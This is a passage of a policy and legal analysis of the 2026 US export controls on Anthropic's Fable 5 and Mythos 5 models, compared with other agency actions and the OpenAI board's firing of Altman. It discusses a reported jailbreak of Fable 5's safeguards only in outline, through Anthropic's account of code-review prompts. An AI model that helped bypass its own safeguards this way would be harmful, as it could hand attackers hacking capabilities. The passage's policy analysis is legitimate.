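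On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

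Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unspecified "national security threat". Amodei asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw anything, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

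At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prohibiting it from giving either model to foreign nationals without a license, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

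### The stated ground

News organizations that saw Lutnick's June 12 letter described its reasons differently. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing export laws about civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

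The two descriptions are compatible. One regulation that Lutnick cited, Section 744.22(b), lets Commerce require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. He seems to have invoked that standard without giving facts showing that the models met it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

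The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies a second power in the letter, the authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

Neither power fits the order well. The regulation applies to a list of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Most customers use Claude over the internet without receiving a copy of it, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access,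 which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked it. Mayer Brown did find public evidence of the risk itself, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

### The explanations that followed

Over the next few days, officials said far more off the record than on it. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, another version of Politico's report, explains that the anonymous officials it quotes were not authorized to discuss the episode. Their remarks are evidence of what some officials thought, but the Commerce Department had not adopted them as its reasons.

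David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's AI "czar", gave the fullest early account under his own name. In a post on X summarized by Fortune (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

The harsher explanations came from unnamed officials, one quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and another in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a different reason. The table also includes a House committee hearing with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported on the hearing on July 17.

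| Date | Who gave the explanation | Content | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick, in his letter | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | The stated ground |
| June 13 | Anonymous officials, in Politico | Amazon's findings, checked with the NSA; controls were "a last resort" | Probably elaboration |
| June 13 | Sacks, on X | A jailbreak that Amodei refused to fix | Probably elaboration |
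| June 13 | Anonymous sources, in Axios | "Lack of seriousness"; other models were below the level of Mythos | Elaboration, or a new ground from the same facts |
| June 13 | Semafor's report | Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Elaboration if officials knew before the letter, otherwise a new ground |
| June 14 | Anonymous senior official, in Fox Business | Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, and lost trust | Elaboration, or a new ground from the same facts |
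| June 15 | Anonymous official, in Axios | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The same, with some sign of pretext |
| June 26 | Lutnick, in a second letter | "Significant progress" and adequate safeguards for Mythos 5 | New decision on new facts |
| June 30 | Lutnick, in a third letter and on X | A new evaluation of the risk, and promises by Anthropic | New decision on new facts |
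| July | Kessler, to the House committee | The government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model | Restates the ground in broader terms |

On the night of June 12, Anthropic wrote that it understood the jailbreak to be the government's concern and that officials had described one to the company verbally. Anthropic had no motive to supply the government with a reason, so its statement is good evidence that officials had the jailbreak in mind when they acted, rather than finding it later. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg, however, mentioned the jailbreak when describing the letter's contents. The jailbreak also supports the stated ground, because a foreign intelligence service could use it too.

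A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not easily explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had. The suspected Chinese access would explain it better and is also the rationale closest to what Lutnick wrote. Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned of the access or who was responsible. It is unclear from the public record whether the information reached officials before 5:21 p.m. on June 12, in which case it was probably part of the original rationale, or on Saturday, in which case it was a new one.

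"Recklessness" is just as hard to classify. Officials were complaining about Anthropic's response to their calls on Friday, which came before the order, unlike the April 20 letter in the invented case. But the facts are disputed. The senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached, while a source close to the company denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

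Even if the official was right, the remark can be read in two ways. The company's attitude may explain only why officials issued a compulsory order instead of negotiating further, with the jailbreak still their reason for acting. Or the attitude may have been a separate ground for the order, which export control law does not obviously allow. The official quoted in Axios also said that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", which someone concerned only about diversion would have had little reason to add.

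That remark is the best public evidence of pretext, but it is weak. Sacks rejected suggestions that the controls were related to the Pentagon dispute. Several companies had raised the alarm, and the controls ended after about two weeks of technical talks, which is a short time if the motive was retaliation. But officials who wanted to teach Anthropic a lesson could have done so in 18 days. Messages like the February ones in the invented case would settle the question, but nobody outside the government has seen what officials wrote to one another before the letter.

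### From explanation to condition

Lutnick dated and signed his later decisions and tied them to the original reason for the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he wrote in the June 26 letter that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He let listed organizations use Mythos 5, the more powerful model, while the public still could not use Fable 5. Releasing the more powerful model first makes sense if the concern was who could get the technology. His June 30 post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by both models, which implies that the risks had fallen.

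It is less clear what had reduced them. Reuters saw the June 30 letter and reported, in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require licenses again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

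This clause made cooperation a written condition. In mid-June, cooperation had been the subject of an anonymous complaint about Anthropic's behavior. From June 30, the company knew that breaking its promises could bring the controls back, which was a clear improvement in notice. But a promise about future models has little to do with whether Chinese intelligence could misuse Fable 5, so Lutnick was also using an export license to obtain a broader commitment. On X, he described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

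In July, Kessler went further, telling the House committee that developers who skip the review described in the June executive order now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. Developers could reasonably conclude that the review was no longer entirely voluntary, although nobody had announced a change to the order's bar on mandatory licensing.

### Comparable models and technical advice

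The controls did not apply to OpenAI's leading models, which had shown comparable capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic made the same objection. After reviewing a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, it wrote that the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the model found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find without any bypass.

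An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic's comparison was based on what the jailbreak had produced so far, while the government's was based on what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denied this and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of such abilities.

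Judging whether a small demonstration shows that a larger failure is likely is partly a policy choice, as is estimating the effects of small doses from those of large ones in Wagner's example. Amazon's report might help to settle the technical part. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read it and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She is a security specialist, but she got the report from Anthropic, whose models the controls restricted.

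Mayer Brown noted that on June 26 a second company limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's review of AI models, alleges that OpenAI negotiated such an arrangement in late June. Officials therefore seem to have worried about powerful models in general, though they sent a binding order only to Anthropic.

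The NSA is the only technical agency that press reports describe as involved in the decision before the letter went out. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The June 12 letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments have to sign off on license applications but not on these letters. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. In S&P Global's account, he gave no date or finding for any assessment of Fable 5.

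Kessler told Jayapal, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Amazon's warning came on Thursday night and the letter on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation the warning prompted took less than a day. Officials may also have relied on their testing of Fable 5 before its release. That would make the evaluation more thorough but harder to reconcile with the claim that they had approved the release.

### The case for acting first and explaining later

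The government had a better case than its officials presented. On Friday afternoon they had a warning from a company with strong technical staff and strong financial reasons to protect Anthropic, and the NSA thought the warning was sound. The public had been using Fable 5 for three days. If the bypass worked as officials feared, attackers could use it at any time to find flaws, and that knowledge could not be taken back, whereas a mistaken order could be reversed, as this one was after 18 days. Publishing the details would have taught the method to people who had not yet discovered it.

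Officials could also argue that they had tried persuasion first. One told Politico that the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us". They also could not easily have limited the order to China and Russia, because a company that cannot verify nationality cannot tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a customer in Toronto. The order's breadth is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden motive than it looks, even if the order stretched the regulation.

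The need for secrecy justified keeping the bypass method from the public, but Anthropic needed to know it to fix the flaw. The company wrote on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. Lutnick could have added a sentence saying that a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards had raised the risk of diversion and that officials would give Anthropic the details privately. That would have revealed nothing beyond what Anthropic published that night, and it would have put the reason for the controls on record before anyone began talking about recklessness.

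Urgency also becomes a weaker explanation as time passes. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, whether other developers' models had the same capability, what would make Commerce lift the requirement, and whether it had followed the notice procedure for emerging technologies. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so Commerce could respond without making sensitive information public.

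### Industry reactions and a customer's lawsuit

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Many people in that field use such models to find flaws before attackers do, so they had both relevant knowledge and a professional stake. The think tank R Street argued that the government would have applied the controls consistently across the industry if they rested on genuine security concerns. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would avoid crossing the White House.

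Legion, a startup that builds software for lawsuits, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Challengers can still make this narrow kind of argument when most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts usually dismiss challenges to orders no longer in effect. A developer or customer that objects to a short ban may therefore never get a ruling on the reasons for it.

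### The lawsuit over the review framework

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary review system was finished but declined to describe it, saying that its being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued four agencies, including Commerce's export control bureau and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and has not earned the public's trust.

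In its complaint, Protect Democracy asserts that companies cannot know what the government wants and that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". The complaint is a work of advocacy, and in one place it overstates the June episode by treating the 90-minute limit as the directive's deadline. According to press accounts, officials set that limit by telephone before they sent the letter.

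The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld documents, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents.

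The first exemption applies only to properly classified material, which is hard to reconcile with the White House official's August description of the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified part of the document afterward. Either way, the government first said that it did not wish to publish an unclassified framework and now says that the law lets it withhold a classified one. A judge reviewing the refusal would have to decide whether each exemption applies, and could read the pages in private.

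Even a complete victory would not explain the June decision, because the narrowed request does not cover the NSA's review of Amazon's findings or whatever Lutnick read before he signed the letter on June 12. The request covers the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the trusted partners, and the terms AI companies received for a related program that coordinates fixes for software flaws.

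## Enforcement histories from other agencies

Officials may still change their explanations in the two Anthropic disputes. Other agencies' actions, most of them older, are easier to follow from announcement to settlement, ruling or withdrawal. This section covers seven, of which three concern national security and four concern AI or automated products. For each action, it gives the reason officials stated when they announced it, the reason they later defended, any new facts that emerged in between, and the outcome.

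Actions that companies challenged are overrepresented among these seven. Four of them went to court, and it often takes a lawsuit to make an agency open its files. Many other companies comply without complaint, and outsiders rarely learn whether the agency's reasons in those cases were sound. The seven can therefore show some of the ways an agency's stated reason holds up or fails, but not how often it does.

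### The Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies

In January 2021 the Defense Department added Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, to a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Congress had ordered the list in 1998, but the department didn't publish one until June 2020. That November, President Trump barred Americans from trading in the listed companies' shares, which made being listed a serious penalty. The department gave no explanation when it listed Xiaomi, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). After the company sued, the government produced a two-page memo.

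Officials had relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing heavily in 5G networks and AI, which have military uses, and a Chinese ministry had given its chief executive an award for building socialism. The memo misquoted the statute and did not explain how these facts supported its conclusion that Xiaomi met the criteria.

The government's lawyers argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the Chinese military establishment, which they said could mean sharing a common purpose. This supplied the link missing from the memo, but they did not claim that the Chinese state owned or controlled the company. The judge rejected this argument because the ordinary meaning of "affiliated" involves control, and the department's own regulations used the word that way. He also found the evidence weak. Xiaomi's competitors were putting 5G and AI in their phones too, and more than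 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce.

The judge blocked the listing on March 12, three days before the trading restrictions were due to take effect. Xiaomi had already lost about $10 billion in market value by mid-February. In their *Joint Proposed Order* (2021), Xiaomi and the U.S. Department of Defense asked the judge to cancel the listing and return the matter to the department. The cancellation took effect on May 25, according to Willkie's *OFAC publishes frequently asked question regarding Xiaomi Corporation* (2021). ARY News' *Xiaomi rejects US lawmakers' push to add firm to Pentagon military list* reports that nine Republican lawmakers later urged the Pentagon to put Xiaomi on a successor list. Xiaomi is not on the June 2026 version of that list.

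The successor list, under Section 1260H, has broader criteria. A company can qualify through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also featured in the Xiaomi memo, and the statute counts research partnerships as affiliation. In January 2024 the Pentagon listed Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, on this ground alone. Hesai learned of the listing from the published list. In March it sent the Pentagon a detailed rebuttal with a sworn declaration from its chief executive, and in May it sued.

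The trial judge refused to add Hesai's rebuttal to the administrative record because the company had sent it after the decision. The rule that protects companies from reasons the government adds late therefore also excluded this company's reply. Hesai could not have answered in time, since nobody had told it that a decision was coming.

In September 2024, eleven days before a hearing, the Pentagon asked for a postponement, saying that it had new information and would decide again. *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, cites a Financial Times report that government lawyers had concluded they could not win. On October 15, the Pentagon removed Hesai from the list and immediately put it back. The Pentagon now said that the company met four of the statute's definitions instead of one, according to the trial court's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department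 of Defense* (2025). It also found separately that Hesai contributed to China's defense industry, a finding it had previously thought unnecessary.

The Supreme Court's DACA ruling allowed the Pentagon to add reasons for listing Hesai because it had made a new decision. The trial judge upheld the new listing in July 2025, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him on a different point in August 2026. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) held that the Constitution entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before the Pentagon made its decision final.

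The government argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to the Chinese state, for instance by moving assets into new firms. That is a sensible worry about some companies, but the judges wanted to know why it applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list for months. The government also called the lack of notice a harmless error because Hesai had not said what further evidence it would have offered. The judges answered that the new decision contained grounds and evidence that Hesai had never had a chance to address. The added reasons strengthened the Pentagon's case on paper but also made the lack of notice harder to excuse.

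The court remanded without vacatur, leaving the listing in force while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, and did not decide whether the reasons were sound. By then the Pentagon had given a third set of reasons. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in June, cites Hesai's status as a "Little Giant", a Chinese government designation, along with its ministry ties and its location in a special industrial zone. It also alleges indirect ties to the Chinese military. It omits, without explanation, the October 2024 finding that Hesai advertised on military procurement platforms. The new listing did not end the lawsuit over the old one, partly because the old label might still be harming the company's reputation.

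Since December 2024 the statute has required the Pentagon to publish its justification for listing each company, which makes weak grounds easier to challenge. In its June notice, the Pentagon asserted that WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company, has an indirect state owner and indirect ties to a defense agency and the military. On August 7 a judge temporarily blocked the listing after finding all three of the Pentagon's rationales factually deficient, Ropes & Gray (2026) report. In the case of the drone maker DJI, the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation for one finding. According to DroneLife, the appeals court said the trial judge should not have filled that gap with arguments from government attorneys, and sent the question back so that he could examine the classified record.

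### A wind farm near a Navy training range

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. One site lay inside restricted airspace that the Navy used for bombing practice, and the others were within seven miles of it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases. In June, Ralls sent it a 25-page explanation of why the deal was safe. Ralls also answered questions and gave a presentation. According to Ralls, the committee never explained its main concern. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) notes that neither of the committee's two orders described the threat or the evidence.

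President Obama's *Order Regarding the Acquisition of Four U.S. Wind Farm Project Companies* (2012) cited "credible evidence", a phrase from the statute, that the owners might threaten national security. A U.S. Treasury Department press release, *Statement from the Treasury Department on the President’s Decision Regarding Ralls Corporation*, gave more detail. It mentioned the restricted airspace and the company's links to a Chinese turbine manufacturer, but it also called the decision "not a precedent" for other investments, so other foreign investors could not tell how close to a military site was too close. The government later conceded in court that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

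The government kept the same rationale throughout the lawsuit. After the appeals court ruled that Ralls was entitled to the unclassified evidence, the trial judge ordered the committee to disclose it but left the President's order in place. Ralls could then reply in writing, and the committee would send the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a law firm's summary. Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* (2014) reports that the committee handed over 3,487 pages in November 2014.

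The two sides settled in late 2015, and no court ever tested the security reason itself. According to a company statement described in Martin's *CFIUS* (2015), the committee agreed to let Ralls sell the projects to another investor. *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, suggests that the government wanted to avoid a ruling on whether the committee could issue binding orders without the President. On that view, the settlement protected a power that was useful in negotiations with other companies.

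Ralls shows that an official explanation can be consistent without being good. "Credible evidence" of a threat covers almost anything that could turn up later, so officials have little need to change their explanation. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a similar defect.

### Driverless cars in California

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

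On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In its public statement, it cited four numbered provisions of state regulations, which covered unsafe vehicles, misrepresentation of safety information, conduct that creates an unreasonable risk, and the power to suspend a permit immediately. The department had also found that on October 3 Cruise officials showed it video of the crash that ended before the dragging, and that it did not receive the full footage until October 13. Cruise disputed this. The department did not suspend the company's permit for testing with safety drivers, and it gave Cruise steps to follow to get the other permits back.

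The complaint about candor resembles the spokesman's remark about attitude in the invented case, except that the department made it on the first day. In January 2024 a law firm that Cruise had hired reported that employees had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection. The employees had not pointed out the dragging, but the firm did not find that they had intended to mislead. The complaint gained support in November 2024, when Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The charge that the cars were unsafe did not depend on whether Cruise had been candid. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had recovered its driverless permits.

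California's action against Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest US robotaxi service, is too recent to have much of a history. On November 11, 2026, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's November article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

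The restriction closely matches the incidents, since the cars could still use city streets. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls. If officials later rely on a recall to keep the cars off freeways or restrict them in cities, they should issue a new decision.

### An AI writing tool and a chatbot

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of helping its customers deceive consumers. One feature produced detailed product reviews from very little input, and the FTC said some subscribers had generated thousands of them. The commissioners voted three to two to bring the case. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for writing reviews or testimonials, under an order that became final that December.

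A year later, on December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the 2024 complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency was carrying out the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had called for a review of such orders. The announcement did not rely on new facts about Rytr's product. The commission had a new majority, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the original case.

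The FTC announced this change of position openly. Critics could suspect that the legal argument was a cover for the White House's policy. But Ferguson had published his legal objections in a dissent in September 2024, ten months before the plan existed, so he did not invent them to support it, whether or not he was right about the law. Companies that had changed their products because of the Rytr order still had reason to regret relying on it.

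On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. The Garante cited specific articles of the GDPR and found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave out inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages.

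On April 11 the Garante published a list of measures OpenAI had to take for the restriction to be lifted, most of them by April 30. They included a notice explaining how data was used, a way for people to object to that use, and an age check. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on April 28. The authority's grounds stayed the same, but the facts changed because OpenAI did much of what the authority asked.

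The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI called disproportionate. Three of the grounds, concerning legal basis, transparency and age checks, matched those of 2023. The Garante also said that OpenAI had failed to notify it of a March 2023 data breach. This ground was new, although the Garante had known about the breach when it imposed the block, but it raised the point in a separate decision after giving OpenAI notice of the alleged violations. Press reports in March 2026 said that a court in Rome had annulled the fine. The ruling did not concern the block, which had ended almost three years earlier.

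### Rules, dates and conditions

| Action | Ground on the day | Ground defended later | New facts in between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, 2021 | None given | Two facts and a broad reading of "affiliated" | None | Listing cancelled by agreement |
| Hesai, 2024 | Ministry ties | Four grounds, then a different set | "New information", not described in public | Sent back but left in force |
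| Ralls, 2012 | Possible security threat | The same | None made public | Settlement and permission to sell |
| Cruise, 2023 | Unsafe cars and misleading information | The same | An internal review, then an admitted false report | Business closed before driverless permits returned |
| Waymo, 2026 | Freeway incidents | No known change | Two recalls | Freeway rides paused |
| Rytr, 2024 | Tool for fake reviews | Abandoned as legally inadequate | New majority and a White House plan | Order set aside |
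| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy violations | Mostly the same, plus an unreported breach | Changes by OpenAI | Block lifted; fine reportedly annulled |

Among the informative cases, official rationales were steadiest in the Cruise suspension and the Italian block. In both, officials cited numbered rules, tied them to dated findings, and told the company what it would have to do next. Citing numbered rules limited what officials could later claim to have meant. The dates let outsiders separate what officials knew at the time from what they learned afterward, and the conditions gave the companies something to work on besides a lawsuit.

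None of these features is enough by itself. The Pentagon cited numbered provisions for Hesai in 2024 and again in 2026, yet the reasons changed each time. A company can qualify under Section 1260H in so many ways that officials who lose confidence in one ground can turn to another. Publishing specific reasons did not save the WuXi listing either, because a judge thought the facts were wrong. This benefits the public, because a weak ground failed within two months instead of surviving for years behind formulaic wording, as the one in the Ralls case did.

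The company also has to be able to meet the condition for lifting a restriction. The June 2026 notice allows listed companies to ask for reconsideration by showing that the basis for their listing is insufficient or that circumstances have changed. Cruise and OpenAI could change their products. Hesai could perhaps give up a government designation, but it cannot easily move out of an industrial zone or stop dealing with the ministry that oversees its industry.

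Rytr is the clearest exception. The FTC had a statute, a dated complaint, a negotiated order and terms the company could follow, but the order lasted only a year. Careful drafting can stop officials from quietly replacing a reason they want to keep defending, but it cannot bind successors who think the reason was wrong from the start.

A less flattering possible explanation is that the pattern reflects the strength of the officials' evidence. California had a crash on video, and anyone in Italy could open ChatGPT and see that it did not check their age. Officials with strong evidence can easily be specific, and they rarely need a second reason. Officials with thin evidence, as in the Xiaomi case, may write vaguely because they have little to write about. If so, the rule numbers and dates may be more a sign of a sound decision than a cause of one. Seven chosen cases are not enough to show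 which explanation is right, but under either, a company or a judge has good reason to be suspicious of an order that contains no facts.

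## How company boards have explained safety decisions

A company's directors normally don't have to explain their decisions to the public, even when they decide whether to release a dangerous AI model. US courts also review those decisions leniently under the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a challenger rebuts that presumption with evidence such as a conflict of interest or gross carelessness, the judge will uphold the decision if any rational business purpose could explain it.

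A judge may credit a board with a reason that no director ever gave, which is almost the opposite of the *Chenery* rule for agencies. A board that changes its explanation therefore risks little in court, unless it has misled investors or a regulator. The greater risk comes from employees, investors and customers, who can undo a decision by leaving.

Boards seldom publish their explanations, and the three in this section became public for unusual reasons. OpenAI's board fired a famous chief executive, Facebook suspended a sitting president's account, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Only Anthropic was applying an AI safety rule. The cases can show how well a company's explanation held up under outside scrutiny, but not how often boards change their reasons or how they behave without that scrutiny.

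### The firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that after "a deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no example of anything he had concealed or misstated. It mentioned safety only in describing the work of Mira Murati, the interim chief executive.

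Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati within days, wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Many people had assumed otherwise, because OpenAI's leaders had long debated the subject. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter that threatened a move to Microsoft, a major investor, and complained that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had fired Altman, also signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that his company had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and others if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. On November 21 OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their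 seats.

As the first section defines the terms, the firing was probably legitimate, but it was not credible. The directors had not changed their reason in those four days, and no court had questioned their power to act on it. They lost because the people they needed to convince had heard a one-sentence accusation and had no facts to check. The directors may have had good reasons for saying so little, such as fear of a defamation suit. Many employees owned shares in the company and might have opposed the firing even after a detailed explanation.

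The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the November statement had accurately described the old board's reasons, and that the decision came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.

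OpenAI had a stake in these findings. Its board restored Altman's seat on the day it released the summary, and a company that sells AI products benefits from ruling out safety as the cause of his removal. The finding that the old directors had described their reasons accurately is more persuasive because it did not help Altman. O'Brien and Hadero report that Bret Taylor, the new chair, also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

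More detail emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused Sam Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Jurors did not have to decide whether the board should have fired Altman, but Musk's lawyers used former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

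Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reported. She blamed a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor", not any single act, and said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to the live blog by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ (2026) reported. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said Altman told different people opposite things. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," ABC7 News reported.

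In their testimony, the former insiders mostly gave examples of the dishonesty that the board had alleged in 2023, and none of them replaced that reason with another. If Sutskever's account of his year of gathering evidence is right, the directors could have published details at the time and chose not to.

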